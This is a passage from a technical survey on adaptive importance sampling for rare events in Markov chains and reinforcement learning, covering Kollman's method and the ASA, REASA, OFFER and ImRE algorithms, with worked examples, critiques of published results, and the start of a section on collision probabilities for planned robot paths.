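The idea of using estimated values to improve the proposal comes from nuclear engineering. *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations* (2018) traces it to work by Booth on particle transport. A neutron that leaves a reactor core scatters from one collision to the next, and very few neutrons get through the shielding. Kollman (1993), in *Rare event simulation in radiation transport*, modelled the neutron's path as a Markov chain with finitely many states and a nonnegative score r(s, s′) for each transition. The expected total score from state s until the neutron is absorbed plays the role of V(s). The zero-variance proposal for this chain is

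p*(s′|s) = p(s′|s) [r(s, s′) + V(s′)] / V(s).

Under p*, the probability of each transition is proportional to its contribution to V(s). Its importance weight is p/p*, so the weighted target, (p/p*)[r + V(s′)], equals V(s) whichever transition occurs. The tilt for Markov chains in the previous section had the same form, with the favourability numbers x in place of V.

Since the formula requires V, Kollman's algorithm starts from a guess of V and improves it in rounds. In each round, it puts the current guess into the formula to get a proposal, runs k independent simulations from every state until absorption, and uses the weighted averages as the new guess.

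Kollman proved that, with enough simulations per round, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. In ordinary simulation, it shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. The faster rate is possible because the variance is zero when the guess is exactly right. Variance can't be negative, so near the right answer it grows only with the square of the error in the guess. Averaging over enough runs then gives a new guess with a smaller expected squared error, and the next round starts from a better proposal.

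The theorem requires every path to end eventually and every state's value to have a known positive lower bound. Adding a small constant to the score at absorption, then subtracting it from the results, guarantees the second condition. Baggerly, Cox, Kollman and colleagues published the method in *Adaptive importance sampling on discrete Markov chains* (1999), and *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling for Markov chains* (2000) extended the result beyond finite state spaces.

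### Updating after every transition

Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja, in *Adaptive Importance Sampling Technique for Markov Chains Using Stochastic Approximation*, replaced Kollman's batches of complete runs with an update after every transition. Their algorithm is called ASA, for adaptive stochastic approximation. When the simulated chain moves from s to s′ under the current proposal q, ASA makes the update

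V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α w [r + V(s′)], with w = p(s′|s)/q(s′|s).

It then puts the new values into Kollman's formula to reset q(s′|s), keeps the result above a small floor δ, and rescales the probabilities of leaving s to sum to one. Each update uses the weight of a single transition, whereas Kollman's simulations multiply the weights along a whole path, and such products can vary enormously.

Ahamed and colleagues tested ASA on two servers in a row, estimating the probability that the total queue reaches 12 customers before the system empties. The exact probability is 1.47 × 10⁻¹¹. Starting from the natural transition probabilities, ASA found it in about half a second of computing time. Kollman's algorithm had not converged after two hours. In the first round of Kollman's algorithm, almost every simulation ended with empty queues, so the next proposal ruled out emptying the queues but did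 not push the chain towards the threshold. One simulation then ran for 8.9 billion transitions without ending.

When Ahamed and colleagues started Kollman's algorithm from a proposal that overloaded the servers, it was faster than ASA for thresholds of 12 and 50 and slower for 100 and 150. At a threshold of 150, where the probability is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹, ASA took about ten minutes. ASA's main limit is memory, because it stores a value for every state. A network of five servers with a threshold of 50 has about 3.2 million states, which was too many for their implementation.

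ASA did much worse at estimating the mean time until a failure. All the time before the failure adds to the score, so the ideal proposal favours long runs and makes failure even rarer. In the five-server network with a threshold of 5, the learned proposal took 13.6 million transitions on average to reach the threshold, compared with about 2,400 under the natural probabilities. When ASA estimated the probability of failure instead, its proposal needed only 28. Ahamed and colleagues suggest dividing the problem into cycles that end when the system either empties or fails. The mean time to failure is the mean length of a cycle divided by the probability that a cycle ends in failure. Crude Monte Carlo can estimate the mean length, and ASA can estimate the probability. This took about 32 seconds and gave nearly the same answer as the direct method, which took 548 seconds.

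### The REASA algorithm

ASA needs the probability of every transition and a simulator in which the user can change each of these probabilities. Simulators of complex systems rarely offer either. REASA, the algorithm of Frank and colleagues, needs the true probability ε(s), a way to recognise rare-event states, and a simulator in which the user can change how often the event occurs. The user does not need to know the dynamics f and g.

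REASA replaces ε(s) with a sampling rate ε̂(s) and leaves f and g alone. They then cancel in the importance weight:

- w = ε(s)/ε̂(s) if the next state is a rare-event state;
- w = (1 − ε(s))/(1 − ε̂(s)) otherwise.

The paper's printed formula tests the current state instead of the next one, but the algorithm in Frank's thesis has the correct condition.

To choose the rate, REASA splits the value of a state into two contributions. T(s) is ε(s) times the average of r + γV(s′) over rare transitions, and U(s) is 1 − ε(s) times the same average over normal transitions. By the Bellman equation, they add up to V(s). Applying Kollman's principle to the two classes of transition gives

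ε*(s) = T(s)/(T(s) + U(s)),

so the event occurs in proportion to its share of the value. The algorithm estimates everything in this formula as it runs:

1. Start with ε̂(s) = 1/2, T(s) = U(s) = 0 and any initial values V(s).
2. In state s, choose an action from the policy. Trigger the rare event with probability ε̂(s), and let the simulator produce the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Compute the weight w and the weighted TD error Δ = w[r + γV(s′)] − V(s).
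4. Add αΔ to V(s).
5. If the event occurred, move T(s) towards ε(s)[r + γV(s′)]. Otherwise, move U(s) towards (1 − ε(s))[r + γV(s′)].
6. Set ε̂(s) to |T(s)|/(|T(s)| + |U(s)|), but keep it between δ and 1 − δ.

In step 5, Frank and colleagues set the learning rate to one over the number of transitions of that class seen from s, which makes T and U simple running averages. These averages need no importance weights because each covers only one class of transition. Step 5 in the thesis omits the γ that appears in the paper.

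The bounds in step 6 ensure that both kinds of transition can still be sampled. Frank recommends setting δ to a tenth of the smallest ε(s). If ε is 0.001 everywhere, δ is 0.0001, so the weight of a rare transition is at most 10 but the weight of a normal one can reach almost 10,000.

Following these steps literally causes a problem at the start. After the first transition from a state, either T or U is still zero, so step 6 sets ε̂(s) to one of its bounds. With δ = 0.0001, the other kind of transition then takes about 10,000 more visits to appear. It is safer to leave ε̂(s) at 1/2 until both kinds have occurred.

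### Eligibility traces

Like the simplest TD update, step 4 passes news of a disaster back to earlier states slowly. Eligibility traces speed this up. Each state has a trace e(s), which increases when the agent visits the state and then decays. Step 4 becomes

V(s) ← V(s) + α e(s) Δ for every state s,

so a disaster immediately changes the values of the states that led to it. In ordinary TD learning, the trace shrinks by a factor γλ per step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, only the latest state changes. With λ = 1, the updates move each value towards the complete return. This version is called TD(λ).

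In REASA, the factor is γλw, because the steps after a visit also come from the proposal and need correcting. The paper adds 1 to the trace at each visit, while the thesis resets it to 1, which Frank says works better than some alternatives. Either way, the trace contains a product of weights along the path. ASA avoided this product by using one transition at a time.

### A worked example

Let ε be 0.001, and suppose that the target r + γV(s′) is always 1 after a normal transition and 10,000 after a rare one. Then T is 10 and U is 0.999, and the true value is 10.999. The rule gives

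ε̂ = 10/10.999 = 0.909,

so the event occurs in ten steps out of eleven. Its weight is 0.0011, which gives a weighted target of 10.999. A normal transition has a weight of 10.999, so its weighted target is also 10.999. Every step gives the exact answer, and the variance is zero.

| Sampling rate ε̂ | Weighted target, rare | Weighted target, normal | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (natural) | 10,000 | 1 | 99,880 |
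| 0.5 | 20 | 2.0 | 81 |
| 0.909 | 10.999 | 10.999 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 10.1 | 99.9 | 80 |
| 0.999 | 10.0 | 999 | 977 |

Even a rate of 0.5, chosen without knowing the targets, reduces the variance by a factor of more than 1,000. As the rate approaches 1, the variance rises again because normal transitions become rare and receive large weights.

The weight in step 3 multiplies the target but not V(s). Weighting the whole difference, w[r + γV(s′) − V(s)], would give the same average update, but at a rate of 0.909 and with V(s) already correct, the update's standard deviation would be about 35 instead of zero.

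### Losses, varied outcomes and lost income

The rare event in the example is a windfall. If it is instead a disaster with a target of −10,000, the true value is −9.001. The contributions are now −10 and 0.999, but the rate is still 0.909 because step 6 uses absolute values. The weighted targets become −10.999 and +10.999. Because their signs differ, some variance remains. It equals 4|T||U|, which is about 40 here, compared with almost 100,000 at the natural rate. The same formula gives the remaining variance of 8 for the robot in the first section, where the expected loss was 2 and the expected income was 1.

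We can remove this remaining variance without extra simulation, because REASA already keeps separate averages, T(s) and U(s), for the two kinds of transition, and their sum is an estimate of V(s). In this example, the sum is exact once each kind of transition has occurred. The paper uses T and U only to set the sampling rate. Early on, they contain targets computed from poor value estimates, so an implementation that relied on the sum would need to gradually reduce the weight of old targets.

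The formula for ε* treats the target as constant within each class. In practice, a gust may scratch the robot or destroy it. Let mₜ be the root-mean-square target after a rare transition, meaning the square root of the average squared target, and let mᵤ be the same for normal transitions. The expected square of the weighted target is

ε² mₜ²/ε̂ + (1 − ε)² mᵤ²/(1 − ε̂).

Setting its derivative with respect to ε̂ to zero gives

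ε̂ = ε mₜ / [ε mₜ + (1 − ε) mᵤ].

The best rate therefore depends on the root mean square of the targets, while REASA uses the absolute values of their means. This often makes little difference. If the rare target is 0 or 20,000 with equal probability, its mean is still 10,000 but its root mean square is 14,142. The best rate is then 0.934, while REASA's is still 0.909. Using REASA's rate increases the variance from 108.3 to 110.0, which is less than 2%. A similar square-root rule applies to testing trained agents.

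The loss is serious when positive and negative targets cancel within the rare class. If the rare target is +10,000 or −10,000 with equal probability, T tends to zero and the rate falls to δ. With δ = 0.0001, the variance is then about a million, ten times that of ordinary sampling. The best rate would reduce it to 120. Frank acknowledges that the method assumes deterministic rewards and that the sampling rule may need to account for the variance of random rewards.

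Some disasters do harm by ending the agent's rewards. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 per step until a gust destroys it, with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9999. Its value is about 908, compared with 10,000 if there were no gusts, so the gust meets the third condition. But the target after the gust is zero, so T is zero and REASA generates gusts less often than they naturally occur. This is the right choice for minimising the variance, because ε is known and a destroyed robot receives no reward. ASA showed the same effect with mean times to failure. Because of this effect, REASA won't necessarily produce many examples of a disaster for an engineer to study, and it will be slow to correct an initial value of zero for the wrecked states if their true value is very negative.

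### What the convergence proofs cover

Frank and colleagues prove that when the algorithm stores a separate value for every state, V converges to the true values with probability 1, and the sampling rate converges to ε*(s) wherever that lies between δ and 1 − δ. They assume that the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as with 1/n. They also assume that the decision process is unichain, meaning that the agent ends up in the same set of recurring states wherever it starts.

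The proof treats REASA without traces as a special case of ASA. The weights keep the average target correct, so the sampling rate affects only the noise around it. The ASA proof requires the weights to be bounded, which δ ensures. It doesn't require the proposal to reach zero variance, which is usually impossible when adjusting one number per state.

The extension to eligibility traces is weaker. Frank argues that the traces stay bounded because δ limits the weights and each visit resets the trace. But a trace grows whenever γλw is above 1, and a state can go arbitrarily long without another visit. At a sampling rate of 0.909 with γ = λ = 0.7, the trace of an unvisited state grows more than fivefold with every normal transition. The argument holds for λ = 0, or for any λ small enough that γλ times the largest possible weight is below 1.

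When there are too many states for a table, Frank and colleagues use linear function approximation. They describe each state by a list of features φ(s) and estimate its value as θ·φ(s), where θ is a vector of learned parameters. This version uses the same ε and ε̂ for all states. Because states share parameters, the estimates also depend on how often each state occurs, which changes with ε̂. The algorithm corrects for this change with a second weight c, the product of all the weights since the start of the run. They prove that, under the standard conditions on learning rates, the method converges with probability 1 to the same estimates as ordinary TD learning with the same features.

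The product c can have a very large variance. Frank and colleagues note that one can leave c out if normal and rare-event states share no features. This is reasonable if the system returns to its previous state after each event. But if events tend to send the system to particular normal states, making events more frequent also makes those states more common, and without c the estimates can settle on different values.

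These theorems don't show how fast REASA converges. Frank writes that very little can be said about this in general, and that the argument behind Kollman's exponential rate does not apply to REASA. In practice, he observed that the sampling rate quickly approached its best value and then fluctuated around it.

### Why more disasters reduce the error

To explain why REASA should have a smaller error than TD, Frank and colleagues split the value estimate into a normal part and a rare part. They assume that ε is the same in every state, that the system returns to its previous state after a rare event, and that rewards for moving to normal states are similar wherever the move starts. Each part has errors from the estimated transition probabilities and rewards. Of N transitions sampled at the true rate ε, only about εN are rare, so nearly all of the error comes from the rare part. The rare part's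 reward and transition errors are also correlated because they come from the same few samples, which biases the estimate.

For example, 100,000 natural transitions with ε = 0.001 include about 100 rare ones. With ε̂ = 1/2, there are 50,000 of each kind. The standard error of the rare part falls by a factor of about 22, while that of the normal part rises by a factor of 1.4. This argument is informal and does not bound REASA's error, and the paper leaves measuring the bias and variance to future work. The paper also appears to swap the mean lengths of normal and rare periods, giving 1/(1 − ε) steps for normal periods and 1/ε for rare ones, but the formulas that follow use them correctly.

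### Tests on random chains and a ten-city network

Frank and colleagues first compared REASA with ASA and TD(λ) on randomly generated Markov chains. Each chain had ten regular states and one rare-event state, which it entered with probability 0.001 per step. Ordinary transitions gave a reward of about 1 and the rare one gave about 10,000. They set γ = λ = 0.7, tuned the learning rates separately for each algorithm, and averaged the results over 70 runs.

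They counted 2,300 real steps of TD(λ) as one step, which gave it about a 90% chance of encountering the rare event in each counted step. Over 5,000 counted steps, TD(λ) used 11.5 million transitions, while REASA and ASA used 5,000. Both still outperformed it, and their learning curves were almost identical, although ASA had the full transition model and REASA could change only one probability. The average rewards imply a best sampling rate of about 0.27, so REASA probably sampled far fewer rare events in total than TD(λ) did. REASA's advantage came from giving each rare event a small weight, so that no single event threw the estimate off. ASA requires positive rewards, so all the rewards were positive, and the test did not measure the variance that remains when income and losses have opposite signs.

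The second test had both. The task was to evaluate a policy for running a telecommunications network between ten North American cities. Nine links joined the cities in a tree, so any link failure cut some cities off from the rest. The policy added capacity when a link reached 90% of its limit but never built new links. Each link failed with probability 1/1460 per day, about once every four years, and stayed down for about 12 hours. Daily rewards ranged from −10⁷ to 10⁵. Frank and colleagues described the network's state with 271 features and simulated ten years per episode.

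REASA's estimate settled quickly within the 2,000 episodes shown. The TD(λ) estimate fluctuated much more and converged slowly, but it reached the same value in longer runs. After 10,000 episodes, REASA had set the daily probability of a failure somewhere in the network to 0.155, so each link failed about every 54 days instead of every 1,460. Faster convergence saves computation because each simulated day requires a routing calculation.

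The paper gives the natural probability of at least one failure per day as 0.00896, but nine links that each fail with probability 1/1460 give 0.0061. The printed figure would be correct if each link failed with probability 1/1000. If REASA had used 0.00896 in its weights while the true probability was 0.0061, it would have overstated the expected losses from failures by about 46%. Since the two algorithms eventually agreed, the mistake is probably only in the description. But a user who enters the wrong ε will get this kind of error, and running REASA for longer will not reveal it.

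The settings γ = 0.95 and λ = 1 were also risky. At the learned sampling rate, the mean square of an eligibility trace grows by about 5% per day, so a few very large traces could eventually dominate the estimate. Keeping the product c would not have worked, because its mean square would exceed 10²³⁰ by the end of an episode.

Failures in this test were more common than those in the first section, with about 22 per ten-year episode at the natural rate. But with a daily discount of 0.95, the value of the starting state depends mostly on the first few weeks, and only about one episode in nine has a failure in the first 20 days. Neither experiment tested REASA on events with probabilities near 10⁻⁶. Every failure also stayed costly under the fixed policy, but that may change when an agent uses REASA to improve its policy, because it can then build spare links.

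### Altering the environment's choices

REASA can make link failures more common, but it cannot focus on the link whose loss would do the most harm. That requires a simulator that exposes more of its randomness. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended ASA to trained agents by treating the environment as a second player that makes random choices, such as how another car moves or how much noise a sensor adds. The method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), requires the natural probabilities of these choices and the ability to change them, but not a model of how a choice affects the next state. APE estimates the probability of failure from each state and raises the probability of choices that lead towards failure.

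Xu and colleagues proved that, when values are stored in a table, APE converges to the true failure probabilities and its proposal converges to the zero-variance one. They tested it on a small grid where the agent fails if it gets stuck or enters a patch of lava controlled by the environment. The failure probability was about 0.004. Crude Monte Carlo took an average of 78,300 steps to meet their stopping rule, and APE took 8,900. APE's estimates also varied about half as much between runs.

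The stopping rule ended a run once the estimate had changed by less than 1% over the last 2,000 steps. For rarer events, this rule can end a run too early. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, a crude estimate would probably stay at zero for all 2,000 steps, and the run would end with an estimate of zero.

For large or continuous state spaces, Xu and colleagues replaced the table with a Gaussian process for the failure probabilities and a normalizing flow for the environment's choices. In simulated driving and a lunar-landing task, they report less bias than the baselines while using orders of magnitude fewer samples. Their convergence theorem covers only the version with a table.

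## Improving the policy when disasters are rare

Under a fixed policy, REASA has time to find a good sampling rate for the rare event. In control, each update changes the policy, and the best rate changes too, because it depends on how much the event lowers the current policy's return. Once the robot learns to stay on flat ground, gusts do little harm, so it makes sense to simulate fewer of them. If the robot then tries a slope again, it may meet too few gusts to learn that the slope is dangerous.

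The best proposal distribution for evaluating the current policy can be a poor one for improving it, because improving the policy also requires comparing it with alternatives. For example, link failures barely affect the value of a telecommunications network with spare routes, but an agent deciding whether to remove those routes needs to see failures in a network without them.

### REASA on the network-design task

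Frank combined REASA with SARSA, a standard control method. SARSA learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s by moving it towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state and action. The agent now had to build the ten-city network itself. On each simulated day, it could build or upgrade one of 45 possible links, or change nothing. Because building matters so much early in an episode, the agent learned to avoid doing nothing and kept building even when the network was already good. Frank greatly improved the results by having the agent first decide whether to change anything and, if so, which link to change.

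REASA brought no such improvement. Its learning curve was nearly identical to ordinary SARSA's, with only slightly lower variance. According to Frank, the agent first learned to build very large networks and then to prune them. Link failures did little harm in such highly connected networks, so they no longer met the definition of a rare event, and changing their frequency made no difference. Frank concludes that the task was unsuitable for the method and leaves finding a better task to future work, so the thesis contains no evidence that REASA improves control.

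Frank also ran REASA on a 26-node network based on AT&T's internet backbone, with 326 actions. The baseline was an agent that built AT&T's actual network one randomly chosen link at a time. REASA achieved nearly 90% of the baseline's performance. Each of its ten runs took almost 30 days on a Pentium 4. Frank did not report running plain SARSA on this network, and credits the two-stage choice of actions for the good designs.

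### OFFER: learning the policy and the proposal together

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) adapts the proposal to the policy as the policy changes. The method alters environment variables, such as wind speed or friction, that are random in reality but can be set by a simulator's user. After each simulated run τ, it updates both the policy's parameters θ and the parameters ψ of the proposal q.

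The first update improves the policy. Policy-gradient methods estimate how the expected return changes with θ by computing

G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ uₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and uₜ measures how much better the outcome was than a baseline. Moving θ in the direction of G makes successful actions more likely. OFFER multiplies G by the run's importance weight w(τ), so the average update is the same as under the nominal distribution.

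The second update improves the proposal by reducing the variance of wG, summed over all the policy parameters. Since the mean of wG does not depend on ψ, it is enough to minimise the mean of w²‖G‖². In its simplest form, with a step size β, the update is

ψ ← ψ + β w²‖G‖² ∇ log q(τ).

OFFER makes runs with a large weighted gradient more likely and other runs less likely. A disaster that lowers every policy's return by the same amount has little effect on the gradient once a suitable baseline removes the shared loss. OFFER therefore concentrates its sampling on events that help distinguish good policies from bad ones.

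Disasters also make it hard to choose a learning rate. Some policy parameters may matter only in disasters, where rewards are thousands of times larger, so no single rate suits both those parameters and the others. OFFER therefore divides each component of the policy update by an estimate of the objective's curvature in that direction.

Ciosek and Whiteson tested OFFER on mountain car, a standard task in which a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth to climb a hill. They added a rare event, with a probability of 0.01 per episode, that shifted the landscape and multiplied all penalties by 1,000. Over 48 runs, the ordinary policy gradient learned to handle normal episodes but made negligible progress on the average penalty, because normal episodes contributed very little to it. OFFER did much better. It raised the probability of the rare event to about 0.8 when the policy could observe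 the event and about 0.9 when it could not. If the two kinds of episode are otherwise similar, the event accounts for about 91% of the expected penalty, so REASA's rule would have given nearly the same rate.

OFFER also learned faster than the baseline in a version with four environment variables, where the rare event occurred only if two triggers coincided. In a fourth test, a simulated robot arm usually worked far from a wall but occasionally near it. OFFER learned to avoid the wall, while the baseline could not solve the task.

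Ciosek and Whiteson prove that θ converges to a locally optimal policy if the proposal can generate every run, θ stays in a region around the optimum where the objective is well behaved, and the weighted gradients don't have extremely heavy tails. They note that a poor proposal only slows convergence, but this isn't guaranteed unless the last condition holds. OFFER also has to sample an event before it can learn to sample it more often. At a probability of 0.01, this takes about 100 runs under the nominal distribution, but at 10⁻⁶ it would take about a million, unless the initial proposal already makes unusual conditions more likely.

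A successor, *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018), replaces the variance criterion. At each iteration, it uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate, to choose the environment distribution that makes the next policy update most useful.

### ImRE: Q-learning with frequent failures

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adapts REASA to edge computing, in which servers at places such as mobile base stations run services for nearby users. As a user moves, the network operator decides which server should run the user's service and whether to keep a backup. Storing a backup has a cost at every step. A server failure has a very large cost if there is no backup or the backup is on the failed server, and otherwise does little harm. The operator's decisions affect the cost of a failure but not its probability.

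Their algorithm, ImRE, takes REASA's weights, its running contributions T and U, its rule for the sampling rate and its limits δ and 1 − δ. It combines them with Q-learning, which differs from SARSA in that it uses the highest-valued next action, whether or not the agent takes it. The error that drives each update is

w[r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)] − Q(s, a).

On average, the weight cancels the change in the failure probability, so the expected update is the same as in ordinary Q-learning at the true failure rate. Siew and colleagues use this to prove that Q converges to the optimal values, even though the sampling rate changes as the policy does. The proof covers the version that stores Q in a table, but not the neural-network version they use for larger problems. They leave the weight out of one expectation in their separate proof that the updates stay bounded, but the proof still works when the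 weight is included.

ImRE stores T and U for each state instead of each state–action pair. With nine access points, this means 360 entries instead of 32,400. But how much harm a failure does depends mainly on whether the action places a backup, so a single rate per state cannot be ideal both with and without a backup.

In the tests, failures occurred naturally with probability 0.01. With nine access points and a failure cost of 15,000, the learned value of one state was about −15 with a backup on a different server, −75 with no backup, and −81 with the backup on the same server as the service. When Siew and colleagues ran the learned policies with failures at their natural rate, ImRE had a lower average cost than three versions of Q-learning without importance sampling, although its storage costs were higher.

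Two of these versions had no option to place backups, so part of ImRE's advantage over them comes from the backups. The third version could place backups and had the same optimal policy as ImRE, so its higher cost must come from how it learned. In the test with three access points, a failure cost 4,000 and the learning rate was 0.05, so one unprotected failure lowered an estimate by about 200, while the delay costs that the agent had to compare were between 2 and 10. With failures in half of all steps, the importance sampling weight is 0.02, which reduces the change to about 4. But noise from failures cannot explain all the results. One of the versions without backups saw no failures in training, yet Siew and colleagues report that the baselines learned only uniform or random policies. That version should have learned a sensible migration policy, so the comparison may overstate ImRE's advantage.

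### Training robots on scenarios they are likely to fail

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to robots controlled by neural networks. They train a small network on past runs to score how likely the current policy is to fail in a given scenario. The proposal mostly picks high-scoring scenarios but gives every candidate some chance of being picked. To correct for this, they draw training batches from the collected data with probabilities proportional to the importance weights. The correction is approximate because it cannot add scenarios that the proposal never picked.

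He and colleagues show that the ideal proposal samples each scenario in proportion to its nominal probability times the size of its training gradient. The same proposal is ideal under OFFER's variance criterion. The risk of failure is an imperfect substitute for the gradient, because the policy may learn nothing from an unavoidable failure but can learn a lot from a near miss. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes a related driving study in which training on both crashes and near misses improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90%. In simulated testing, near misses were a thousand times more common than crashes.

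Training on difficult scenarios can make a policy worse at ordinary ones. He et al. therefore keep the original policy and use a gate that switches to the newly trained specialist only when the predicted risk is high. The table gives failure rates for three manipulation tasks and includes, for comparison, a gated policy with extra training on randomly chosen data.

| Task | Original policy | Random data, with gate | Specialist alone | Specialist with gate |
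|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated) | 1.87% | 1.68% | 2.13% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin (simulated) | 14.40% | 14.00% | 16.30% | 13.30% |
| Physical robot arm | 11.15% | 8.53% | 6.05% | 3.72% |

In both simulated tasks, the specialist alone failed more often than the original policy. The gains over random data are also uncertain, because the LIBERO difference could be due to chance and the physical results come from only 50 weighted trials. The evidence is clearer for a simulated arm stacking cubes and inserting pegs while random forces pushed it. After 12 rounds of training, its failure rate was 2.34% with guided data and 3.36% with random data, and neither version used the original policy as a fallback. For a four-legged robot on rough terrain, the failure rate fell from 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.47 × 10⁻⁴, but nearly half of this improvement came from adjusting the gate's threshold after training.

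He and colleagues also isolated the trade-off in a small classification problem with one general rule and ten regions of exceptions. One training set covered all ten exceptions but little of the ordinary data, and the other covered a single exception and much more of the ordinary data. On the nine exceptions missing from the second set, training on the first set gave 77% accuracy and training on the second gave 45%. On ordinary cases, the accuracies were 71% and 92%. Importance weights cannot make up for the first set's shortage of ordinary data, because they only reweight the examples already in it.

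### Oversampling without weights

Many methods make disasters more frequent in training and never correct for it. If the penalty for overturning is 200,000 units instead of 2 million, the robot's expected loss is 0.2 per crossing. The exposed path is then worth 0.8, which is better than a sheltered path worth 0.5. If the simulator produces dangerous gusts in half of all crossings, the robot overturns in one out of 20. Importance weights correct for the extra gusts, so the exposed path is still worth 0.8. Without them, it appears to be worth 1 − 10,000 = −9,999, and the agent takes the sheltered path.

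Leaving out the weights has the same effect here as multiplying the loss by 50,000. A user who wants caution might accept a less profitable path, but would be unlikely to choose that factor. The factor comes from a sampling rate chosen to reduce variance, so a different rate would produce a different degree of caution.

The weights matter less when the agent can see that the event has occurred and respond to it separately. In the version of mountain car where the policy observed the rare event from the start, the best way to drive in each kind of episode did not depend on how often that kind occurred. When the policy could not observe the event, it had to drive the same way in both kinds of episode, and the best compromise depended on the event's true probability. The best choice of precautions before an event, such as storing a backup, also depends on that probability.

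In adversarial training, a second learner chooses the disturbances. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) warns that an unregulated adversary can produce disturbances so large that they dominate training. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a driving policy trained on a curriculum of adversarial scenarios crashed in 11.8% of adversarial tests, compared with 18.7% for a policy trained on replayed scenarios. These figures show better handling of hostile traffic, but they don't give the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

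If the aim is caution, it is better to put it in the objective and use importance sampling to estimate that objective. For example, multiplying the robot's loss by ten makes the exposed path worth −1, and the user can explain and defend that factor. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) maximises the mean return minus a constant times a measure of its variability. Siew and colleagues offer a cruder method that randomly chooses, for each action, whether to follow a failure-aware policy or one that ignores failures. The user's risk tolerance sets the probabilities, but the mixture isn't guaranteed to be the best policy for that tolerance.

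Importance weights can also estimate how a policy would perform under worse conditions than those it was run in. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) consider an attacker who slightly distorts what the agent observes. They run the agent normally, calculate how far a distortion could change the probability of each action it took, and weight the runs to estimate the worst-case return. They then train the agent to improve this estimate, without any extra simulation. To control the variance, they increase the size of the distortions gradually, use short stretches of each run and cap some of the weights. They tested each agent against 2,328 trained attackers in simulated control tasks, and their method had better worst-case performance than earlier ones.

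Their worst case adjusts the probability of each action separately, lowering it for good actions and raising it for bad ones. The adjusted probabilities need not form a single probability distribution, so the weighted return is a training signal and may not match the return under any real attack. Reweighting also cannot reveal a disaster that is missing from the recorded runs.

### What the simulator must allow

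| Method | What the user must be able to change | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| REASA with SARSA, ImRE | How often the rare event occurs | Its true probability and which states count as rare |
| OFFER | The distribution of the environment variables | The probability of each run's random conditions under both distributions, or at least their ratio |
| He and colleagues | Which scenario or disturbance the robot meets | The nominal probability of each candidate |
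| Andam and colleagues | Nothing | The agent's action probabilities and how far a distorted observation could change them |

REASA and ImRE assume that the agent's latest action does not affect the probability of the event. Suppose the robot overturns with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶ when it drives fast and 10⁻⁶ when it drives slowly. If the simulator overturns it in half of the crossings at either speed and applies one average weight, both speeds look equally dangerous, and the agent learns to drive fast. The weight has to depend on the action, so it should be 4 × 10⁻⁶ for fast crossings and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for slow ones. Setting these weights requires knowing how speed affects the risk, which is often what the user is running the simulation to learn.

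It is usually easier to change an earlier cause that the agent does not control, such as the gust, and let the simulator's physics determine whether the robot overturns. The importance weight then depends only on the probability of a gust, even if driving fast makes the gust more dangerous.

Some disasters come from the agent's own random choice of actions rather than an outside event, for example when it occasionally steers off a ledge. The user can then leave the simulator unchanged and sample from a different policy that makes the mistake more often. For a single action, the weight is its probability under the agent's policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy. Over several steps, the weight is the product of these ratios. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) shows that exact weights of this kind recover the correct average gradient, but only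 if the sampling policy's action probabilities are accurate.

Another option is to start each practice episode from a state that imitates the failures a learning agent will cause. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses randomised states of this kind to train a separate recovery policy for simulated robots. This needs no importance weights if the recovery policy can learn a good response to each state, since that response does not depend on how often the state occurs. The simulator must let the user set the starting state. Training took between 3 and 10 million steps per robot, and the quality of the recovery policies still varied between environments.

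## Estimating the collision probability of a planned path

OFFER and REASA learn their proposals because the user does not know in advance how much each condition matters. The problem can be easier for a robot that follows a planned path. If its motion is roughly linear and its errors are normally distributed, the user knows the nominal distribution and can calculate, before running any simulations, which errors lead to a collision. But the estimate has to be quick, because many robots replan every few seconds while they move.

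### The controller and the limit

Wind, wheel slip and sensor errors push a robot off its planned path, and a feedback controller steers it back, but the planner chooses the path as if the robot could follow it exactly. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) looks for the optimal path with at most a probability α, for example 1%, of a collision anywhere along it. Some planners, such as the one in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026), apply the limit to each moment separately, which is a much weaker requirement. A path with a 1% risk at each of 100 time steps could have a total risk anywhere between 1% and 100%.

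Janson and colleagues assume a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. "Linear" means that the robot's next state, such as its position and velocity, is a linear function of its current state and the control input, plus noise. "Gaussian" means that the noise in the motion and in the sensors is normally distributed. "Quadratic" means that the controller minimises a weighted sum of the squared deviations from the path and the squared corrections, with weights chosen by the user.

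The robot cannot observe its deviation exactly, so a Kalman filter estimates it. At each step, the filter predicts the new deviation from its last estimate, then moves the prediction towards the latest measurement, by more when the sensors are more accurate. The controller multiplies the estimated deviation by a precomputed matrix to get the correction.

Let zₜ contain the true deviation at step t and the filter's estimate of it. Since every operation is linear,

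zₜ₊₁ = Mₜzₜ + nₜ,

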